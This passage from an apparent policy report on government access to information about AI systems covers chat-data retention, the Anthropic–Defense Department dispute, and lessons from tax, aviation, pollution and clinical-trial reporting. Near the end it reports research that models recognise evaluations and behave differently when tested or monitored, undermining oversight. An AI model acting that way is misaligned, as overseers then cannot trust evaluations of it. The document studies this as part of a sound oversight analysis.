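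For the 20 million chats, the court relied on three protections: OpenAI strips out identifying details, a protective order limits how the publishers use the data, and only their attorneys may see it. The first is the least reliable, because a chat that mentions a job, an illness and a small town may still identify its writer. The court's order also left an archive that would not otherwise have existed. Investigators could seek a warrant for parts of it, although the publishers are private companies and their own access was not state surveillance.

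In Canada, OpenAI was criticized for telling the police too little. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and the company banned it after human review. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led it to contact police. American and Canadian law allow a company to disclose data in an emergency but do not require it, as *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes, so the decision was OpenAI's. The company has since made its threshold more flexible, and The Logic reports that OpenAI would now refer the account to police.

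A lower threshold will catch more attackers, but also many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose 10 in a million users are planning violence, and reviewers report nine of them and one in a thousand of the others. The police then receive about 1,009 reports, nine of which are about people planning violence. A company could show whether its threshold was too low by publishing how many people it referred and how many of the referrals police found useful. OpenAI's transparency page has no count of referrals about violence.

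### Self-censorship

People may also avoid a subject because they think someone might be watching, even if nobody is. The best-known studies compare behavior before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much internet data the agency collected.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views were about 20 percent lower after the disclosures than before, and he estimated an immediate drop of nearly 30 percent. Traffic to these articles had been rising before the disclosures and began to fall afterward, while less sensitive articles showed no similar change in trend.

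A single break in a trend can have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism, so part of the later fall in views may have been a return to normal. The comparison with less sensitive articles helps rule out a general decline in Wikipedia traffic, but not a decline in curiosity about terrorism. Penney also had only total view counts, so he could not follow individual readers.

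The economist Catherine Tucker and the privacy advocate Alex Marthews used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. Paid raters scored how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskiest terms fell after the disclosures, by about 2.2 percentage points in an early version of the study. This effect is much smaller, and the study's design is stronger because it covers many terms and countries. But some of the drop may not be self-censorship, because people may have made the same searches on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users and grew quickly that summer.

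The evidence on AI users is much thinner. For a 2024 study, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that they weighed privacy against usefulness, and that some removed or changed personal details before typing. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the study was about sharing data with companies, not fear of the state.

The retention order would allow a better test. OpenAI could compare how often people discussed illness, crime or politics in temporary chats before and after they learned that the company was keeping those chats, and use less sensitive subjects as a control. Unfortunately, the researchers would need to analyze conversations that people thought they had deleted.

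Companies can reassure users with promises about retention, or with encryption and "private processing", which aim to keep even the company from reading a conversation. Abdalla cautions that the protection from these technical measures depends on how a company builds them. The measures also make it harder for the company to notice someone planning an attack.

### Pressure on a company

A government that buys from a company, or can block its sales, may use that leverage to pressure the company on other matters. The largest recent dispute of this kind was between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

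According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

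Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company.

Visibility played little part in this dispute. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them because it could not see the department's prompts or alter a model once the department had deployed it. The department had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret clearance, and it tested new models with its cloud providers before approving them. In its four-page justification, the department complained of a "black box" that might contain backdoors, and of Anthropic's terms and its conduct in the press, but it did not cite any flaw found in the vetting or testing. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

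The department's leverage therefore came from contracts, buying power and procurement law. If anything, knowing more about Claude weakened the department's case. Its demand was about the contract, and Judge Rita Lin agreed that it could choose another supplier. But the penalty also covered contractors' dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to the military.

In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first letting it respond. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain label under a different law. The majority thought that law covered what a supplier does, whatever its motive, while the dissenting judge thought it covered only deliberate subversion, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade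 group that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the department's case that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker one to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for payroll.

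A request to OpenAI is a closer example of leverage that depends on knowledge. Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved organizations. Officials could ask this only because they knew about the model before its release. But the request was about the model itself, and safety may have been a good reason for it.

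A register that lets officials suspend registration, as Hadfield proposes, would give them more power than the Defense Department had, because they could threaten a developer's sales to every business in the country, not only to the government and its contractors. A law could reduce the danger by listing the only grounds for suspension, guaranteeing a prompt hearing, and keeping officials who buy AI out of the decision. The disagreement between the two courts suggests that the grounds would need very careful wording.

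### Theft of the files

Hackers have attacked regulators' files. In January 2024, they broke into a US government system that plants holding dangerous chemicals had used to report their vulnerabilities and security plans. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that ran the system, said the data was encrypted and found no evidence that the hackers had taken any, but warned that they might have had access to it. In 2016, hackers took companies' earnings results from the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system before publication. According to the commission, traders made at least $4.1 million by using those results.

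A register of frontier models would attract spies as well as thieves. Even if the register didn't contain the models, a list of their dangerous abilities and unfixed flaws would help someone who wanted to misuse or attack one.

Suppose each of ten developers has a 2 percent chance per year of having its file stolen, and the regulator has the same chance of having its copies of all ten stolen. If these risks are independent, the regulator's copies raise the chance that a given developer's information is stolen from 2 percent to about 4 percent. They raise the chance that all ten files are stolen in a year from practically zero to 2 percent, because one break-in at the regulator would be enough.

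Publishing a document removes the risk that someone will steal it, and lets outsiders check what the developer says. But a developer can't safely publish a flaw it hasn't fixed. It can include the flaw in a confidential filing, though the public then has to trust both the developer and the regulator.

A register could publish a model's name, uses and responsible company, and leave the sensitive details with the developer. Officials could read those details at the developer's offices or request particular items, as the European Commission does with its documentation form. This avoids a central store of secrets, but in an emergency officials could not quickly search every company's records for the same flaw.

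### New purposes for old records

A government may keep information secure and still use it for a purpose it did not mention when collecting it. For years the American tax agency, the IRS, encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, and those returns were confidential by law. In April 2025 the agency agreed to help immigration officials find people, and by August it had given them about 47,000 addresses. Judges have disagreed about whether this was legal. Immigrants who stop filing because of it will disappear from the tax records, making the records less useful for collecting taxes.

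Officials could reuse AI filings for purposes other than the original one. A compute report collected for safety might help an export official decide which chips to restrict, or help a military buyer bargain over price. Some of these uses could benefit the public, but a developer that expects them has more reason to report as little as the law allows.

The EU's AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. American census law goes further by barring the Census Bureau from using a person's answers for anything but statistics, and an employee who reveals them can go to prison. But Congress suspended this protection during World War II, and the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service information on individual Japanese Americans in Washington.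 Deleting old records prevents officials from reusing them even if a legislature later repeals the limits on their use.

### Scott's four conditions today

Scott thought the worst disasters required four conditions: a society ordered through official records, overconfident planning by experts, a state willing and able to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. The United States, the European Union and China all meet the first condition to some degree, though the United States has the least complete records of private AI because it has no national register.

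The United States partly meets the condition on force, because its government was willing to use heavy penalties against Anthropic, but a court struck some of them down. The government shows little sign of planning to redesign society around AI. Civil society was also far from weak. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs for Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Immigrants whom a government agency tracks with AI have no such allies at hand, and for them the conditions on force and resistance are much closer to being met.

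The EU has the most elaborate categories and puts considerable faith in them. It can impose large fines, but companies can challenge these in court. In 2026 it delayed its high-risk rules, and it kept the registration of exempt systems after civil society groups objected to ending it. The EU does not meet the last two conditions because it changes its plans this readily.

China comes closest to meeting all four. Its filing system covers most public chatbots, and officials can keep a chatbot off the market. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, an ambition that resembles what Scott called high modernism. Independent groups have little room to object. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence of a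 large, costly and long-running campaign by Chinese police to silence critics. The account centers on one user's requests, so it is weak evidence of the campaign's true size.

Even in China, a failure like that of Tanzania's villages is not the most likely result. Companies there compete over how to build and sell AI, so one mistaken design is less likely to spread everywhere. The more immediate harm is to people who want honest answers to political questions.

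### The case for letting the state see

If governments do not collect this information, companies still have it. Hadfield argues that private companies are then left to decide how much risk is acceptable, which she calls a democratic deficit. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI alone decided what would justify calling the police. Canadian voters can remove a government that sets such a threshold badly, but they cannot remove OpenAI's leaders.

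This is a strong argument against leaving the knowledge with companies alone, but it holds only if citizens can also watch the state. The public learned how thin the Defense Department's justification was because Anthropic sued and the department had to produce its records. Most figures on government demands for chat data come from the companies that received the demands. Under Hadfield's confidential register, officials would learn more about AI, but citizens might learn nothing unless a legislature, court or independent auditor could inspect it.

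Oversight bodies also need people who understand the technology. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced an initiative to provide them with expertise and tools. This may be useful, but OpenAI also supplies AI to the Pentagon, so these bodies will need some experts who don't depend on a vendor. The register could show the public the number of filings, and each suspension with its legal ground, without revealing any model's weaknesses.

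## Reporting schemes that have worked, and why

Long before AI, governments sometimes got accurate information from people who had reasons to withhold it. The evidence on reporting schemes for taxes, medical trials, aviation, pollution and land is good enough to suggest why they worked, though all of them have gaps.

### Income that someone else reports

In most rich countries, employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker, and banks report the interest they paid each customer. This is called third-party reporting because the information comes from someone other than the taxpayer. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested its value in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them. Ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns, so they can't show how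 much people cheat in general.

Danish tax evasion was close to zero on income that third parties had reported, but substantial on self-reported income. The next year, the tax agency sent some of the filers letters threatening an audit, which raised self-reported income but had no effect on income the agency already knew about. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes paid in full because they were unable to cheat rather than unwilling to.

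An employer is a reliable source on wages because it deducts them from its taxable profit, so understating them would raise its own tax while lowering the worker's. American figures are consistent with the Danish ones. For 2014–2016, the IRS estimated that taxpayers misreported 55 percent of income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of sole proprietors. They misreported 6 percent of income with substantial reporting, and 1 percent when the payer also withheld the tax. These figures compare different kinds of income, earned by different kinds of workers, so reporting may not explain the whole difference.

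The American estimates are also weaker for recent years. The IRS projects that people paid about 85 percent of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time. Its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that most of this projection assumes people complied as much as they had in earlier years. The projection therefore could not show whether a new reporting rule had worked. It also can't fully cover foreign income, illegal activity or digital assets.

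Third-party reports are much less useful if officials can't act on them. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' declared revenue with reports from their customers, banks and other sources. It wrote to almost 8,000 companies whose revenue looked too low and asked them to correct an old return. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10 to 20 percent did so. When the letter included the authority's own figure, 36 percent of the companies that amended their returns declared exactly that amount. But for every dollar of revenue that companies added, they added 96 cents of costs, most often under the heading "Other Administrative Costs".

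Suppose a company added $100,000 in revenue. Ecuadorian companies had to give 15 percent of their profits to employees and pay 25 percent tax on the rest, so the company should have owed an extra $21,250 in tax. If it also added $96,000 in costs, it owed only $850 more. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, because companies that understated their revenue had a reason to understate their costs too, to avoid looking suspiciously unprofitable. Even so, the outside reports corrected only the number they covered. A compute report has the same weakness if a cloud company confirms how many chips a developer used but only the developer knows how much of that work was training.

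### Outcomes declared in advance

A medical trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent level. On average, half of the false positives will look like benefits, so the chance of finding at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. If researchers can choose their main outcome afterward, they can present that result as a success. They are supposed to name the main outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American register that opened in 2000.

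Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later were registered before publication, and only two found such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers might once have presented as the main result.

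Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, because a lot else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing the trials. Fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market, although nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. Tougher comparisons don't explain the fall, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods.

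The early trials also tended to have easier targets, such as lower blood pressure or wider arteries. Kaplan and Irvin's tables allow a rough check. Among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterward, so easier targets can't be the whole explanation. A more serious problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000. Researchers registered these trials before publishing the results, but they can't have used the new register before the trials started, so at best registration stopped them from switching outcomes near the end.

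Most very large trials fail to show a benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of 120 very large trials, or about 28 percent, favored the treatment on the main outcome. That rate falls between the early heart trials' 57 percent and the later ones' 8 percent. Registration probably explains some of the drop among the heart trials, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

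Clinical trial registration may work even though officials have rarely enforced the register's rules, because many leading journals will not publish a trial that wasn't registered in advance. This gives researchers a strong reason to register, and anyone can then compare the outcome in the article with the one in the register.

### Close calls in the air

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System,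 which opened in April 1976.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, helps fund the system, but NASA receives the reports. According to NASA slides, the FAA expected the anonymity this gave reporters to "increase the flow of information". The regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* also bars the FAA from using a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

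Pilots who report their own violations to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) get some protection from punishment in return. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years, and the protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

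At NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to ask what happened. They then remove all identifying details, and NASA destroys the original. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that a navigation chart and the controllers' own chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, and promised a correction.

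By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Pilots have a reason to report anything that might count as a violation, and NASA encourages them with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" This resembles defensive reporting by American banks, except that a pilot describes the event in detail and an expert reads the description.

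The system can't correct hazards itself, and because reporting is voluntary, its counts don't show how common a hazard is. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. It also needs money to pay experts to read the reports. An undated InvestigateWest article described about ten part-time experts handling record numbers of reports on a budget that had not grown since 1997.

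### Pollution by the pound

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The Toxics Release Inventory has published the figures for each plant since 1989, but it doesn't limit what a plant may release. In general, a plant with at least ten full-time employees in a covered industry must report a chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways.

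Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Publicity probably contributed. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

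Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so some of the reported fall may not have happened. Hamilton and the political scientist Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions that plants reported. Plants could also stop reporting once they fell below the reporting threshold. The economist Lori Bennear estimated that this might account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

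Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical and releases 4,000 of them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,950. Its use is now below the reporting threshold, so the inventory shows a fall of 4,000 pounds when the real fall was 50. A threshold based on training compute could mislead in the same way if a developer's next model took slightly fewer operations to train and dropped out of the official count.

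A pound of a mild irritant also counts the same as a pound of mercury in the inventory's totals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by lowering the reporting threshold for some long-lasting poisons (to 10 pounds a year for mercury) and building a model that weights releases by toxicity and exposure. The inventory has been a successful source of public information about particular plants, but it is a much less reliable measure of how far pollution fell.

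### Land registers

Land registers have lasted for centuries because land stays where it is and neighbors will usually object to a false boundary. Their effects are hard to isolate, but two studies link them to growth and better government. Michelle D'Arcy, Marina Nistotskaya and Ola Olsson recorded the development of official land registers, or cadastres, in 159 countries over the past thousand years, and found that economies tended to grow faster after a state introduced one. In earlier work, D'Arcy and Nistotskaya found that countries that had better land records when they became democratic went on to provide better public services.

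These studies support the idea that land records strengthen a state. But a state needs surveyors, clerks and courts to make a cadastre, so a good one may be a sign that the state was already capable.

The benefits to landholders are easier to test. Some squatters near Buenos Aires received legal titles while their neighbors did not, because the former owners of the neighbors' plots were contesting the expropriation in court. The economists Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that families with titles invested more in their homes but gained little access to credit. People who benefit from an entry in a register have a reason to keep it accurate. But they may also use it to exclude others, as happened to villagers whose shared rights did not fit on the cadastral maps Scott describes.

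### Six features of the successful schemes

No scheme has all the features that seem to have mattered, but each of them appears in at least one:

- **A second party with no reason to lie.** Employers report wages, and neighbors dispute false boundaries.
- **A stable unit to count.** A dollar of wages or a plot of land means much the same thing from year to year.
- **A benefit to the reporter.** Pilots avoid penalties, researchers can publish, and landholders get a title.
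- **Independent checks.** Danish auditors examined returns at random, and air monitors exposed doubtful pollution figures.
- **A reader who can use the report.** Experienced pilots read about close calls and know whom to alert.
- **Revision when the proxy fails.** The EPA lowered the mercury threshold when pounds proved a poor measure of danger.

These schemes were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't prove that the features described here caused their success. But they suggest that a benefit to the person reporting can partly make up for the lack of a second party who reports the same information. Danish employers report their workers' wages, so workers can't easily hide that income, even though they gain nothing from the reporting. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake, so the FAA has to make reporting it worthwhile.

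The main AI instruments compare poorly on both of these features.

| Instrument | Second party | Stable unit | Benefit to reporter | Independent check | Able reader | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | No | No | Little | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| EU high-risk database | No | Partly | Little | Partly | Untested | Yes |
| Compute reports | Sometimes | Partly | No | Possible | Partly | Easier in EU than California |
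| System cards | No | No | Some | Partly | Partly | By developer |
| Company usage statistics | No | Partly | Some | Little | Partly | By company |
| New York layoff notices | No | No | No | Little | Partly | Proposed |
| China's chatbot filings | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluators inside companies | By invitation | No | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the AI reporting schemes, compute reports are the most like wage reports, at least when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company would have to falsify its own accounts to hide a large training run. Hadfield's proposed register would also involve a second party, the buyers of AI models, but they would confirm only that a model is registered.

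China's filings do well because officials test the models themselves, but those tests also enforce censorship. The six features help officials get usable information, whatever they want it for.

### What a developer would get for reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting scheme that would give developers a benefit as well as a duty. Developers would report their training methods and upcoming training runs only to the government. They would share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers that did the same. A company that found a new way to misuse its model could therefore warn its competitors without revealing how it had trained the model, and would receive their warnings in return.

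The proposal includes near misses, as the aviation system does. Existing collections such as the AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, mostly record harms. A database like that would have listed the crash of TWA Flight 514, but not the other crew's near miss six weeks earlier.

Developers may still worry about their reputations and lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could lead some companies to test less thoroughly. They suggest removing the developer's name from reports to competitors and protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part. Anonymity would be harder than in aviation, which has many thousands of pilots. If only four companies could have built the model in a report, the others may easily guess which one did.

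Legal protection would also need to be narrow. The FAA waives the penalty for an honest mistake, but not for an accident or a deliberate violation. An AI company with broad immunity could report a danger it had knowingly ignored and avoid paying the people it harmed. An engineer at the company resembles a pilot more than the company does, because the engineer may know about a mistake that managers would rather not report and has a career to lose.

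### Whether overseers can use what they are told

A reporting scheme also needs a competent recipient. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving these reports should have the security to protect them, the technical skill to understand them, the authority and staff to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. They describe this combination as a new capacity that governments will have to develop. Different agencies might receive different reports, with biosecurity specialists, for example, reading those on biological risks.

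*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines whether overseers can evaluate what they are told. Rost rates six arrangements on six qualities, including accountability, legitimacy and the power to correct a system. One of the arrangements, international nuclear inspection, serves only as an analogy. The table shows how many qualities Rost rates "strained" or "failing" in each of the other five.

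| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Software used in criminal sentencing | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

Oversight works best for medical devices, even though many are more complicated than sentencing software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before a device goes on sale, collect reports of injuries, and order a recall. This suggests that legal powers and experience matter as much as how simple the technology is. But the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, and it has lost about 15 percent of its staff. Its reviewers can understand each device but may not have time to monitor them all. By early 2025, only three of the European Union's 27 member states had named both authorities required by the AI Act.

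More staff would not overcome the limits of testing AI models. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, whereas a test of an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Some models also recognize tests and change their behavior. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80 percent accuracy. Even an overseer with full access to such a model might not know what it would do in ordinary use. Records of ordinary use would help, though a model might also behave differently when it recognizes monitoring.

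Rost chose the framework and made all the ratings alone, and acknowledges that another analyst might disagree. The most capable models in the sample are also under the weakest rules, so the ratings can't show whether capability or weak rules cause the trouble. Rost's two most convincing points don't depend on the ratings: inspectors can't count a model's abilities as they count centrifuges, and a model can undermine its own evaluation.

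A regulator can use some powers, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model, without knowing exactly how the model works, as long as it has the legal authority. The UK institute, by contrast, has staff who can evaluate advanced models, but companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't stop a release it considers unsafe.

### AI reports that led to a correction

Few reports about AI systems have clearly led someone to fix the system, and the best-documented case began with an outside audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published the error rates of face analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the software, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

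Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4 percent and Kairos's was 22.5 percent, far above the rates of the companies named in the first audit. The first audit had not covered Amazon or Kairos, so we can't tell whether they had improved too. The comparison between the two audits is still good evidence that public test results can push companies to act. The tester was independent and used the same photographs both times, so the results were comparable.

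Other cases are harder to verify, such as the flaws OpenAI says it fixed in its monitoring of internal agents and the AI that the Labor Department and NASA said they had stopped using. Rost reports that several jurisdictions restricted or withdrew sentencing software after criticism and that some FDA-authorized medical devices were recalled, but does not trace any of the recalls to a particular report.

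Developers may fix more flaws than the public record shows, since they have little reason to announce fixes made before release. NASA publishes examples of its aviation alerts with replies from the responsible airport or FAA office, so readers can see what the recipient promised to change. An AI regulator could do the same with developers' replies once the developers have fixed the flaws.
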